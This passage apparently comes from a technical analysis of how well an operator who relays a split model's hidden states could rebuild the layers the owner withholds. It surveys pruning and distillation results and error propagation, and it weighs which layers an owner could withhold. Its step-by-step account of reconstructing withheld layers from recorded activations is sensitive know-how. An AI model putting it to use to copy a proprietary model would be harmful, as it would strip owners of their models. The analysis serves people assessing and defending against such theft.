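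The 69% for Llama-3.1-8B is the best result in the table, but it is slightly misleading because the recovered share depends on how badly the model does without repair. OLMo-2-7B with seven layers removed ends up at almost the same accuracy as Llama-3.1-8B, about 60%, but its share is 1% because it had lost so little to begin with. Either model would be useful to a thief. The real failure is Qwen3-14B, which scores not far above guessing with 13 layers removed and hardly improves with the matrix. Yun and colleagues give no error bars, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

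The results look worse when measured by perplexity. Averaged over three collections of text, perplexity is 8.50 for the intact Llama-3.1-8B and 2,398 with seven layers removed. The matrix lowers it to 27.81, which is still more than three times the original. With 11 layers removed, perplexity after the repair is 74.01. Neither result comes close to meeting a tolerance of 0.5, the example that Long and colleagues give for the excludability ratio.

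Most of the remaining error does not seem to come from a shortage of data. Yun and colleagues varied the number of sequences for the seven-layer gap:

| Sequences | Tokens | Average perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32,768 | 30.19 | 59.31 |
| 32 | 65,536 | 27.81 | 60.01 |
| 64 | 131,072 | 27.23 | 59.99 |
| 128 | 262,144 | 25.89 | 60.04 |

Fitting the matrix on eight times as much text lowers perplexity by about four points, while accuracy stays flat after the first doubling. This is consistent with a matrix approaching the best result any matrix can achieve on this objective.

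The objective is part of the problem. Yun and colleagues trained the same matrix further on 5,000 sequences to make the whole model's next-token probabilities match the original's. Perplexity fell from 27.81 to 17.08, still twice that of the intact model, and accuracy rose to 61.79. An operator who holds all the layers after the block could do this too, since running the recorded $X_\text{post}$ through those layers gives the original probabilities.

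The type of text seems to matter more than the amount, at least for models trained to follow instructions. Replacing C4 with Wikipedia text changed Yun and colleagues' average accuracies by at most 1.09 points, but both are ordinary prose. In *ReplaceMe*, Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025) fitted a similar map to an instruction-trained Llama 3 8B with a quarter of its layers removed. Accuracy was 56% with web text and 62% with instructions paired with answers. This difference favours an operator who records real customer traffic.

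### What a more restricted matrix loses

An unrestricted $M$ for Llama-3.1-8B has $4{,}096^2$ free entries. To find out which of them matter, Yun and colleagues split the fitted matrix into a symmetric part, which is unchanged when rows and columns swap places, and an antisymmetric part, whose entries change sign under the same swap. The first fitted $M$ in the example above splits like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

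The two parts were of similar size in the real models, as one would expect of a matrix with no special structure. Yun and colleagues also tried keeping only the diagonal, which lets each number in the hidden state affect only itself. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with perplexity on WikiText-2:

| Part of $M$ kept | Accuracy, 7 removed | Perplexity, 7 removed | Accuracy, 11 removed | Perplexity, 11 removed |
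|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 60.01 | 21.35 | 53.92 | 54.98 |
| Symmetric | 57.24 | 68.11 | 51.26 | 175.72 |
| Antisymmetric | 55.18 | 313.14 | 50.63 | 182.54 |
| Diagonal | 43.89 | 501.16 | 48.54 | 1,076.74 |

The table overstates how much the restrictions hurt performance, because Yun and colleagues cut pieces out of one fitted matrix instead of fitting the best symmetric or diagonal matrix directly. Shopkhoev and colleagues did fit a diagonal matrix directly, though for a slightly different map and other tests. The diagonal matrix kept 88.4% of the intact model's accuracy, compared with 89.6% for the full matrix, but its perplexity was much worse, at 89 against 21. A matrix that could only rotate or reflect had a perplexity of 701, so changes of scale evidently matter a great deal.

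Scale is the whole idea behind LinearPatch, which Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Linear Patch Revives Layer-Pruned Large Language Models*, designed for pruned models. They argue that deleting layers does much of its harm by leaving the hidden states the wrong size for the next layer. LinearPatch measures the average magnitude of each coordinate before and after the gap and multiplies by the ratio. A few special tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text, have values above 1,000 that would distort these averages. LinearPatch therefore first mixes the coordinates with a fixed rotation $H$, which spreads the extreme values out, and afterwards undoes it:

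$$W = H D H^\top$$

Here $D$ is a diagonal matrix of scales. The resulting matrix is always symmetric and has only 4,096 adjustable numbers. Yun and colleagues describe LinearPatch as a restricted version of their least-squares problem. This is true of the matrix's form, but Chen and colleagues compute the scales from ratios rather than by minimising the squared error, so LinearPatch may not be the best matrix even of that form.

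ReplaceMe restricts the input instead. In the last layer before the gap, it applies an unrestricted matrix $T$ to the output $F$ of the feed-forward network, and passes everything else in the hidden state, $Y$, through unchanged:

$$X_\text{post} \approx F\,T + Y$$

Pruning benefits because $T$ can merge with a weight matrix already in that layer, so the model gains no extra parts. Shopkhoev and colleagues also tried applying the matrix to the full hidden state, with a fit that matches the direction of the states rather than minimising squared error. Accuracy rose only from 63.4% to 64.0%, and perplexity fell from 15.9 to 13.5. The restriction therefore does little harm, but it requires the operator to see $F$ and $Y$ separately. An operator who runs the layer before the block can do this, but one who only relays hidden states usually can't, except perhaps in networks built on vLLM, which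 sends the two separately.

Yun and colleagues compared all three methods on the same gaps in Llama-3.1-8B, with average perplexity over the same three collections as before:

| Method | Accuracy, 7 removed | Perplexity, 7 removed | Accuracy, 11 removed | Perplexity, 11 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 42.60 | 2,398 | 44.68 | 5,828 |
| LinearPatch | 53.27 | 66.06 | 52.39 | 252.52 |
| ReplaceMe (least squares) | 59.68 | 35.69 | 51.58 | 204.07 |
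| Ghosted Layers | 60.01 | 27.81 | 53.92 | 74.01 |

In the LinearPatch row, rescaling alone restores 10.67 of the 17.41 points that the full matrix restores with seven layers removed. More than half of the 69% may therefore come from giving the hidden states the right size, which is little evidence that the matrix has captured what the layers computed.

These papers disagree about how well minimising squared error works. Chen and colleagues report that training their patch this way made it overfit, meaning that it suited the training examples better than new text. Yun and colleagues minimise the same kind of error and get better results than LinearPatch. They use 65,536 tokens, which gives 16 equations for every unknown in each column of $M$, so severe overfitting would be surprising in their setting.

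### Layers that look linear because they do little

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, seem at first to promise the operator much more. They measured how well a matrix predicts the hidden states after a layer from those before it, in models including GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM. After centring both sets of hidden states and scaling each set to a total size of 1, they calculated

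$$\text{linearity} = 1 - \min_A \lVert \tilde X A - \tilde Y \rVert^2$$

A perfectly linear layer scores 1. The real layers scored about 0.99.

Most of that score comes from the residual connection. If a layer's updates are a tenth of the size of the hidden states, a matrix that predicts no change has a squared error of $0.1^2 = 0.01$ and scores 0.99, even though it contains no information about the layer. Razzhigaev and colleagues cite small updates as part of the explanation, and linearity dropped significantly when they subtracted the entering state and tested the update alone. An operator should therefore judge a fit by its error relative to $\Delta$ and ignore high scores on $X_\text{post}$.

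The linearity score for one layer is also weak evidence about a gap of seven. Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that layers which each look linear can combine to produce nonlinear behaviour, although a block of exactly linear layers would itself be linear, since multiplying matrices gives another matrix. They also found that in some layers of OPT-1.3B, occasional tokens have very large errors that an average would hide, and they suspect that these rare cases strongly influence what the model does. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) locates the difficulty in the feed-forward networks. It fits linear substitutes for them to almost 900,000 word pieces and concludes that transformers do not simply avoid their nonlinear functions and behave linearly.

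A linear map across many layers is more plausible when the model is doing only one kind of thing. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) studies single facts, such as which instrument Miles Davis plays. For one relation at a time, it approximates the route from the hidden state for "Miles Davis" to the final hidden state that produces "trumpet" by a matrix and a constant vector:

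$$o \approx W s + b$$

Each relation has its own matrix, which comes from the derivative of the model's own calculation. The paper lists normalisation as a limitation, since the model doesn't pass on changes in the scale of $s$ as a matrix would. A replacement block has a harder task, because one matrix has to serve every relation, topic and sentence. This suggests that a matrix could work better for an operator who needs a model for one narrow job than the results on general text imply, although these papers don't test this.

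### Easy layers and hard ones

The largest obstacle to applying these results to theft is the choice of layers. Someone pruning a model wants to remove the layers whose loss degrades it least. In their main experiments, Yun and colleagues chose the run of consecutive layers whose input and output states point in the most similar directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, that meant layers 23 to 29 for the seven-layer gap and 19 to 29 for the eleven-layer gap, counting from zero. A defender can instead withhold the run whose input and output states point in the least similar directions.

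There is some direct evidence that withholding a block of layers that changes the state a lot would work against a linear map. Shopkhoev and colleagues removed eight consecutive layers from Llama 3 8B at every possible position, refitting the replacement matrix each time. Accuracy fell as the states entering and leaving the block became less similar. Pruners can calculate this similarity from a small sample of text to find blocks that are easy to replace, and a defender could use the same calculation to find blocks that are hard to replace. The experiment covers only one model, one gap size and linear replacements.

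Defenders may have to choose more carefully which layers to withhold as models grow. When ReplaceMe filled the gap left by removing a quarter of the model, Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters kept 88%, 92% and 97% of their accuracy, respectively. The largest kept 91% with 37.5% removed. Bigger models apparently contain more layers they can do without, and withholding those would protect very little.

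The pruning results are also a low estimate of what an operator could do. Yun and colleagues use a matrix because they want a faster model, and a larger replacement would undo the speedup from deleting layers. An operator who wants to reconstruct the missing block doesn't need to keep the replacement small, and can train one with its own attention and nonlinear functions.

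## Training a nonlinear replacement block

An operator can train a nonlinear replacement block by adjusting its weights until its outputs resemble the recorded ones. In the experiment closest to this situation, one trained layer replaced about ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B. By a rough comparison on one test, the model kept as much accuracy as it did when a matrix replaced seven layers. Other experiments came closer to the original model's quality, but the experimenters had the original weights and could see inside the part they were replacing.

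### What a matrix leaves out

Take a replacement that computes its update $h(x)$ from a token's own entering state $x$ and ignores all other tokens. Let $m(x)$ be the average of the true updates $\Delta$ over all tokens that enter with that state. The expected squared error then splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \Delta - h(x) \rVert^2 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\lVert \Delta - m(x) \rVert^2}_{\text{missing context}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\lVert m(x) - h(x) \rVert^2}_{\text{poor fit}}$$

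Only attention can reduce the error from missing context. Suppose the token "bank" enters with state (1, 0) in two equally common sentences, and the withheld block adds (0, 4) in the one about rivers and (0, 0) in the one about savings. Without attention, the replacement block must give the same output for both, and the best it can do is (0, 2), which has a squared error of 4 each time. Adding neurons doesn't help, because the information that distinguishes the sentences is in another token.

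In a real model, the two states entering the withheld layers would already contain some context from earlier layers, so a replacement without attention misses only what the withheld layers' own attention adds.

Nonlinear functions can remove the error that comes from a poor fit. In the earlier example of a neuron that no matrix could represent, the block added $3\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ to the second number of the state. A matrix combined with one such neuron fits all three recorded tokens exactly.

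A wrong neuron can also fit these recordings. For example, $6\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$ also gives 0, 0 and 3 for (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). But for a new token (2, 2), it adds 15, while the true neuron adds 9. A more flexible replacement can fit the recordings in more ways, so the operator needs more varied recordings to rule out the wrong fits.

### Fitting by gradient descent

There is no formula for the best nonlinear replacement, so the operator has to search for it. Let $r_\theta$ be the update that the replacement computes with weights $\theta$. The aim is to minimise the squared error over all recorded tokens:

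$$\min_\theta \sum_t \big\lVert x_t^\text{pre} + r_\theta(x_1^\text{pre}, \dots, x_t^\text{pre}) - x_t^\text{post} \big\rVert^2$$

At each step, the operator runs a batch of recorded sequences through the replacement, measures the error, and calculates how a small change in each weight would affect it. They then move every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. This is gradient descent, the method that trained the original model. It doesn't guarantee the best possible weights, but the operator can start from the best matrix, $M$, by having the replacement compute $xM$ plus a nonlinear part whose output weights start at zero. Before training begins, the replacement is then exactly as good as the matrix.

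Training goes over the same sequences many times, so the operator has to store them in full, not just the two running totals that are enough to fit a matrix.

The size of the error means little without something to compare it with. Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024), in *Puzzle*, describe a method that NVIDIA uses to make large models cheaper to run. They train replacement blocks on a normalised error, where $o_p$ is the original block's output and $o_c$ is the replacement's:

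$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{MSE}(o_p, o_c)}{\text{MSE}(o_p, 0)}$$

A value of 1 means that the replacement does no better than outputting zeros. When the replacement is fitted to full hidden states, dividing the error by the size of $\Delta$ is better, because 1 then means no better than leaving the layers out.

### One layer in place of ten

In *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (2024), Chen, Hu and colleagues (not the team behind LinearPatch) describe LLM-Streamline, the experiment that most resembles the operator's task. They removed a run of consecutive layers and trained one small network to turn the hidden states entering the gap into those leaving it. They trained it only on these pairs of hidden states, using squared error and no signal from the rest of the model.

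They trained on 30,000 texts for 20 epochs. The collection they sampled from has 6 billion tokens across 5.49 million texts, an average of about 1,100 tokens per text, so 30,000 texts would come to roughly 33 million tokens if they used the texts in full. That is about 500 times as many as Yun and colleagues typically used for a matrix.

The table shows average accuracy on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks when the replacement was a transformer layer. The layer counts are calculated from the reported parameter savings. The models without a replacement had one fewer layer removed, so the recovered share is a slight underestimate.

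| Model | Layers replaced by one | Intact | No replacement | Trained layer | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 32 | 63.2 | 36.9 | 57.1 | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26 of 80 | 71.3 | 64.2 | 68.8 | 65% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 9 of 32 | 62.9 | 47.0 | 57.4 | 65% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9 of 32 | 49.2 | 44.0 | 45.2 | 23% |
| Llama-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 49.2 | 34.6 | 38.5 | 27% |

As with matrices, Llama-3.1-8B recovers well and Llama-2-7B poorly. The recovered shares aren't directly comparable with those for matrices because the benchmarks differ. But both teams used HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible ending for a short passage. Llama-3.1-8B kept 84% of its original HellaSwag score when a trained layer replaced ten of its layers. It kept the same share when the matrix from Yun and colleagues replaced only seven, and 67% when the matrix replaced eleven. The trained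 layer evidently captures something that a matrix can't. The extra data probably explains little of the difference, since more text barely improved the matrix's accuracy.

Accuracy can also be misleading. On Llama-2-13B, the model with a trained layer scored 53.1, below the 54.5 for the model with no replacement. Excluding one small test of pronoun reference reverses the order, with 54.6 for the trained layer and 53.6 for no replacement. On that test, the model with no replacement scored 64.4, well above the intact model's 51.0.

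Chen and colleagues suspected that damaged models were answering correctly by chance on questions where the original had low confidence. They therefore added a measure called stability, the share of questions on which the original and altered models are both right or both wrong, with more weight on questions the original answered confidently. This is slightly looser than the "same outputs in use" standard, since two models can both be wrong with different answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, stability was 53.7% with no replacement and 80.7% with the trained layer. The copy therefore still differs from the original on many questions, even though it recovers most of the lost accuracy.

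The trained layer does much worse on arithmetic. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems that require a written solution. Llama-2-7B solves 16.5% of them when intact and 1.8% with the trained layer, slightly fewer than with no replacement layer. Baichuan2-13B, which is better at maths, falls from 53.2% to 5.5%. One wrong step can ruin a written solution, so small errors in the hidden states may do more damage here than on a multiple-choice question. The 77% is therefore little reassurance to an operator who wants a model that can reason through a problem.

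### Choosing the network

A transformer's layers usually share one design, so the surviving layers tell the operator what the withheld ones look like. A replacement with that design and the full number of layers could in principle reach zero error, because the withheld weights are one of its possible settings. A smaller network usually can't, but it has fewer weights to learn. Chen and colleagues used small networks because they were trying to shrink the model. They compared several on Llama-2-7B:

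| Replacement | Accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 45.8 | 83.7 |
| Feed-forward network, half width | 46.0 | 80.7 |
| SwiGLU network | 44.2 | 83.3 |
| SwiGLU network, half width | 43.8 | 82.6 |
| Transformer layer, random start | 45.1 | 81.2 |
| Transformer layer, copy of first removed layer | 45.2 | 82.7 |
| Transformer layer, copy of last removed layer | 45.6 | 81.9 |
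| Transformer layer, average of removed layers | 44.4 | 79.2 |

A plain feed-forward network does as well as a transformer layer, even though it has no attention. Perhaps attention in these late layers adds little to what the entering state already contains. But the transformer layer may also have needed longer to train. Its error was still falling after 20 passes over the data, while the feed-forward networks had levelled off by the tenth. Chen and colleagues also trained it with steps a hundred times smaller. After one more pass with a loss on the model's next-token predictions, the transformer layer reached 46.7 and the feed-forward network 46.3. The choice between them makes little difference for layers that are easy to remove, but it could matter much more for layers where attention is important.

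### Choosing the starting weights

The last four rows of the table indicate how much an operator loses by not having the original weights. A block initialized from a copy of the first removed layer scored 45.2 and one initialized randomly scored 45.1, so the original weights made almost no difference to accuracy, though they improved stability by 1.5 points. Initializing from the average of the removed layers was worse than initializing randomly, presumably because the average of several layers doesn't compute anything useful.

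This is encouraging for the operator, but it concerns a single layer replacing nine. One layer can't reproduce nine whatever weights it starts from, so the starting weights may matter little because the replacement is too small. In a full-size replacement, the original weights would reproduce the nine layers exactly, while random weights would start far from that solution.

Operators can do better than starting from random weights by copying a surviving layer next to the gap, because that layer already uses the right coordinates. Chen and colleagues tested only copies of removed layers, so their results don't show how well a neighbouring layer would work.

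An operator could also start from a public model related to the target. If the owner made the target by fine-tuning an open model, the open model's layers are probably close to the withheld ones and in nearly the same coordinates, so the operator only has to learn what fine-tuning changed. This would be by far the easiest case, and an owner who sells access to a fine-tuned open model should assume that operators will try it. A separately trained public model is much less convenient because its coordinates won't match.

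### No targets inside the gap

Suppose an owner withholds layers 10 to 17. The operator sees what enters layer 10 and what leaves layer 17. The seven hidden states in between never leave the owner's machine, so the operator can't train a separate replacement for each layer. They have to train all eight replacements together to match layer 17's output, which many different sequences of intermediate states could produce. If the owner splits the withheld layers across two machines and the operator relays the data between them, the operator also sees the hidden state at the split and can train the replacements on each side of it separately.

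Engineers who compress their own models don't have this problem. Bercovich and colleagues trained a replacement for each layer of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the original layer's input and output, a method they call blockwise local distillation. They say this is easier than training a whole model because each replacement has to imitate only one fairly simple function, gets correct inputs from the original model, converges faster, and tolerates larger training steps. Each token also provides more training information. In a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, a replacement has 4,096 numbers to match for each token, while ordinary training on text supplies only the identity of the next token.

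Two studies of swapping attention for cheaper mechanisms give some evidence for this. Bick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers to SSMs*, found that a converted model did substantially worse when trained only to match the original's final predictions than when first trained to match its layers. Zhang, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *LoLCATs*, trained all the new attention layers at once, each to match the output of the one it replaced. The later layers had up to 200 times the error of the earlier ones. Hidden states tend to grow with depth, which may explain some of that gap. But training all 126 attention layers of Llama-3.1-405B together failed to produce a usable model, so Zhang and colleagues divided the layers into short groups and trained each group separately.

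An operator trains the replacement block to match the activations that leave the withheld layers. This target guides each layer less directly than a separate target for every layer would, but more directly than the model's final predictions would. The guidance becomes less direct as the owner withholds more layers, because the training signal has to pass back through more of them. Owners can therefore make the replacement harder to train by keeping a long run of layers on one machine, even if no single layer is hard to imitate.

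The operator has one advantage over Bercovich and colleagues. When engineers train many replacements on the original model's activations and then combine them, each replacement receives slightly wrong inputs from the one before, and the errors can accumulate. If the operator has only one gap to fill, all the layers before it are original, so for any given text the replacement gets exactly the input it would have had in the original model.

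### Experiments with a target for every layer

Puzzle starts with a set of more efficient designs for each layer, such as a narrower feed-forward network, attention with fewer key and value heads, or no attention. Bercovich and colleagues trained these designs on 1 billion tokens, and a search then picked the combination that would lose the least quality at the desired speed. After layer matching alone, the resulting 51-billion-parameter model scored 78.39 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, against 81.66 for the original. Training the whole model on a further 45 billion tokens raised its score to 80.20.

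Matching with less data worked almost as well. In a separate comparison, the MMLU score was 78.27 with 0.25 billion tokens and 78.54 with 1 billion. The score on MT-Bench, which rates a model's conversational answers out of ten, differed more, rising from 8.51 to 8.98.

The matching contributed only a small part of these scores. Bercovich and colleagues also built a model of about the same speed by only deleting parts of layers, with no training, and it scored 75.40. Replacing the deleted parts with trained blocks and searching again therefore added about 3 points. When the team used only old books from Project Gutenberg for the training and the search, the score was 74.84, lower than with deletions alone. An operator whose recordings cover too narrow a range of text might benefit just as little from training.

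The attention conversions are a sterner test of whether one mechanism can learn to imitate another, because the replacement has a different design. Ordinary attention compares the current token with every earlier token, so its cost grows quickly with the length of the text. For query, key and value vectors $q$, $k$ and $v$ of width $c$, the output at position $n$ is

$$y_n = \frac{\sum_{i \le n} \exp(q_n^\top k_i / \sqrt{c})\, v_i}{\sum_{i \le n} \exp(q_n^\top k_i / \sqrt{c})}$$

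Linear attention replaces the exponential with a product of two learned functions:

$$\hat y_n = \frac{\sum_{i \le n} \phi_q(q_n)^\top \phi_k(k_i)\, v_i}{\sum_{i \le n} \phi_q(q_n)^\top \phi_k(k_i)}$$

The query now factors out of the sums, so the model can keep running totals instead of every past key and value. Zhang and colleagues trained $\phi_q$ and $\phi_k$ to minimise the squared difference between $y_n$ and $\hat y_n$. Some versions also used ordinary attention over the most recent tokens. They then slightly adjusted the attention weights so that the whole model predicted text well again. Neither step was enough by itself. After only 40 million tokens of training, the converted Llama 3 8B averaged 73.1 on a set of standard tests, against 74.2 for the original.

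That small budget is possible because the converted model keeps nearly all of the original's weights. The matching stage leaves the query, key, value and output matrices and the feed-forward networks unchanged. For Llama 3 8B, it trains about 17 million weights, or 0.2% of the model. An operator reconstructing withheld layers would have to learn those layers' matrices and feed-forward networks too.

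Bick and colleagues converted Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, to Mamba-2 layers, which carry information along the text in a running state. Their method, MOHAWK, has three stages. It first matches the table of weights that each layer uses to mix tokens:

$$\min_\phi \lVert \text{TeacherMixer}(u) - \text{StudentMixer}_\phi(u) \rVert_F$$

Here $u$ is the output of the original model's preceding layer and $\phi$ stands for the new layer's weights. MOHAWK then matches the outputs of the attention blocks. Finally, it copies the original model's remaining weights and trains the complete model to match the original's predictions. Boundary pairs can't support the first stage because attention weights never cross the network. A version that kept four of the 24 attention layers averaged 66.0 on a group of tests, compared with 67.2 for Phi-1.5. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM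 Hybrids* (2026) uses the same three stages, again training each layer independently on the original model's activations.

Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *RADLADS*, converted Qwen2.5 models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters to linear attention using 350 to 700 million tokens. They report quality close to that of the originals.

| Experiment | Tokens for layer matching | Tokens for later training | Result | What an operator would lack |
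|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, LLM-Streamline, Llama-3.1-8B | About 33 million, reused 20 times | None | 57.1, against 63.2 intact | A free choice of layers, and a removed layer to start from |
| Bercovich and colleagues, Puzzle, Llama-3.1-70B | 1 billion | 45 billion | 80.20, against 81.66 intact | Targets inside the gap, starting weights, and a free choice of layers |
| Zhang and colleagues, LoLCATs, Llama 3 8B | 40 million for both stages | Included in the 40 million | 73.1, against 74.2 intact | Attention outputs, and almost all the final weights |
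| Bick and colleagues, MOHAWK hybrid, Phi-1.5 | 5 billion for all stages | Included in the 5 billion | 66.0, against 67.2 intact | Attention weights for each text, and all the feed-forward networks |
| Goldstein and colleagues, RADLADS, Qwen2.5 | 350 to 700 million for the whole conversion | Included in that total | Close to the originals | The complete original model |

The methods were evaluated on different tests, so their results can't be used to rank them. They also divide training differently between layer matching and later stages. Puzzle uses 45 times as many tokens for later training as for matching. For the 405-billion-parameter model, Zhang and colleagues used 70 GPU-hours for matching and 384 for later adjustments. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026), which uses LLM-Streamline as a comparison method, instead devotes 80% of its budget to matching and 20% to next-token prediction.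 Its replacement starts from a block of the original model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507.

### Without the original weights

In Puzzle, nearly every trained part starts as a cut-down version of the original. A narrower feed-forward network keeps the neurons that contribute most to the output, and attention with fewer heads starts from averages of the original heads. The 1 billion tokens are therefore the training needed to restore a cut-down layer. Training a layer from scratch would presumably take more, but Puzzle gives no figure for it.

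Bercovich and colleagues trained one model from random weights. It had the full design of Llama-3.1-70B, and after 10 billion tokens it scored 23.42 on MMLU, no better than guessing among four answers. This shows that knowing a model's design is of little use by itself. It is weaker evidence about an operator, who would already have most of the layers trained and would be fitting the rest to recorded activations. The missing experiment is to replace eight layers with random ones and train those on only the outer boundary pairs.

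That experiment should also let the owner choose the layers, because Puzzle's results depend heavily on a search for changes that do little harm. A simpler search that dealt with one layer at a time gave an MMLU score of 70.74 after matching, instead of 78.39. When Bercovich and colleagues picked trained blocks at random, subject to the same speed limit, the model scored only 66.02, even after 10 billion tokens of further training. The full search left layers 16 to 42 at their original size, which suggests that these layers are the hardest to replace with smaller blocks, so an owner deciding what to withhold could start with them.

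## From activation error to the quality of the whole model

A replacement block can ruin a model even when its error at the boundary is small, and a larger error sometimes does little harm. The effect depends on the direction of the error, how the surviving layers respond to it, and what the operator uses the model for. Training the replacement through the surviving layers can undo much of the damage, but it takes more compute than fitting hidden states alone and doesn't always give a better result.

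### Equal errors with unequal effects

Let $h$ be the correct hidden state leaving the withheld block and $e$ the replacement's error, so that the next layer receives $h + e$. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss on the model's final prediction. For small errors,

$$\mathcal{L}(h+e) \approx \mathcal{L}(h) + g^\top e + \tfrac12\, e^\top H e$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss in each direction, and $H$ is the Hessian, a $d \times d$ matrix that gives its curvature.

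The slope term is zero if the loss measures how far the next-token probabilities are from the original model's. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. The correct hidden state therefore minimizes the loss, so the slope there is zero. *REAL-Q* (2026), a method for rounding the weights of language models, uses this to reduce the loss to the curvature term, $\tfrac12 e^\top H e$.

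Suppose that hidden states have two numbers and that

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

An error of (0.1, 0) adds $\tfrac12 \cdot 100 \cdot 0.1^2 = 0.5$ to the loss. An error of (0, 0.1) is the same size but adds only 0.005. If these were the average increases over a text, the first would raise perplexity from 8.5 to 14.0 and the second to 8.54. An error of (0, 0.5) has 25 times the squared error of (0.1, 0) but adds only a quarter as much loss.

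Layer-wise regression ignores this difference because it weights errors equally in every direction. That doesn't matter if the replacement can fit the block perfectly, but a single matrix can't, so least squares may reduce a large, harmless error rather than a small, damaging one.

### Weighting errors by their effect

The obvious fix is to minimise $e^\top H e$ instead of the plain squared error. But for a model with $d = 4{,}096$, $H$ has 16.8 million entries and differs from token to token. *BRECQ* (2021), a method for rounding the weights of image networks, uses a much cheaper approximation that weights the error in each coordinate by the square of the loss gradient there:

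$$\sum_i g_i^2\, e_i^2$$

An operator can calculate these gradients without the withheld weights, by working backwards from the model's prediction through the layers after the gap.

The approximation ignores interactions between coordinates. If the next layer uses only $x_1 - x_2$, an error of (0.1, 0.1) has no effect and an error of (0.1, −0.1) changes the difference by 0.2, but both get the same weighted error. *FIMA-Q* (2025), which works on vision transformers, therefore adds terms that capture some of the interactions.

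Some evidence suggests that weights of this kind pick out the damaging errors. *Not All Tasks Quantize Equally* (2026) used squared gradients to predict how much damage rounding each part of a vision model would do, and the predictions correlated with the measured loss at 0.88. But *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (Wagner, Roux and colleagues, 2025) tried several loss functions for repairing pruned language models and found no significant difference in final quality. The repaired layers kept about half of their original weights, so the remaining errors may have been too small for the weighting to matter. Replacing several whole layers leaves larger errors, so the weighting could matter more, but the expansion behind it also becomes less accurate.

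### How later layers change the error

The surviving layers have their original weights, so they add no mistakes of their own. But they compute their updates from a slightly wrong hidden state, which makes the updates slightly wrong too. If $e_\ell$ is the error after layer $\ell$ and $\delta_\ell$ is the change in that layer's update, then

$$e_\ell = e_{\ell-1} + \delta_\ell, \qquad \lVert e_\ell \rVert^2 = \lVert e_{\ell-1} \rVert^2 + \lVert \delta_\ell \rVert^2 + 2\, e_{\ell-1}^\top \delta_\ell$$

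The last term determines whether the layer amplifies or dampens the error. If the incoming error is (1, 0) and the update changes by (0.5, 0.5), the error grows to (1.5, 0.5), which has length 1.58. If the update instead changes by (−0.5, 0.5), the error shrinks to (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71.

In the worst case, errors grow exponentially with depth. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) proves that if a layer's update changes by at most $K$ times the change in its input, the layer multiplies the error by at most $1 + K$. Over 20 layers, this bound allows the error to grow by a factor of about 7 for $K = 0.1$ and more than 3,000 for $K = 0.5$.

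Trained models do much better than this. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B to four bits and tracked the error through its 64 layers. On web text, the final error was about 15% of the size of the hidden state. When they rounded a version of the model with random weights, the relative error was 6.7 times as large, even though rounding distorted the weights by about the same amount.

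The difference arises because, in the trained model, the error each layer adds tends to point against the error coming from earlier layers. To test whether this opposition kept the error small, Chen and colleagues changed the direction of the errors added in layers 17 to 48. Removing the opposing part made the final relative error 2.94 times as large, and reversing it made the error 8.41 times as large.

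This is encouraging for the operator, whose surviving layers are also trained. But rounding adds a small error at every layer, while a replacement block adds a possibly large error at one point. Nobody has shown that the layers after a gap would dampen that kind of error equally well. An operator can check by running both the recorded and the reconstructed $X_\text{post}$ through those layers and comparing the outputs.

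If the owner withholds two separate blocks, the first replacement will distort the inputs to the second. *AA-SVD* (2026), which compresses the matrices inside each layer, deals with this by fitting each part to approximate the original outputs from the distorted inputs. Its errors levelled off in the later layers, whereas those of an earlier method kept growing. Wagner and colleagues compared similar choices of input and again found no significant difference.

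### From scores to written answers

The last step of the model, the softmax function that turns token scores into probabilities, can magnify an error. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that when layers were missing, the hidden states and token scores often stayed close to the originals in direction, while the probabilities changed much more. This can happen because softmax depends on the differences between scores. Suppose the original model gives two tokens scores of 20 and 18, and the damaged model gives them 18 and 20. The two lists of scores have a cosine similarity of 0.994, close to the maximum of 1, but the odds have gone from about 7 to 1 in favour of the first token to about 7 to 1 against it.

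Multiple-choice tests can miss changes in a model's next-token predictions. In the rounding experiment, Chen and colleagues found that the most likely next token changed at 10.7% of positions on web text, yet average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 points.

Errors do more damage when the model generates text, because each token it produces becomes part of its input. A perplexity test misses this effect because it always supplies the correct preceding text. If a repaired model has a 1% chance of a serious mistake at each token, and the mistakes are independent, it has only a 13% chance of writing 200 tokens without one. Real models sometimes recover from a mistake, but a mistake also makes further ones more likely.

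He and colleagues removed eight feed-forward layers or eight attention layers from Mistral-7B-Instruct without repairing it:

| Test | Intact | 8 attention layers removed | 8 feed-forward layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
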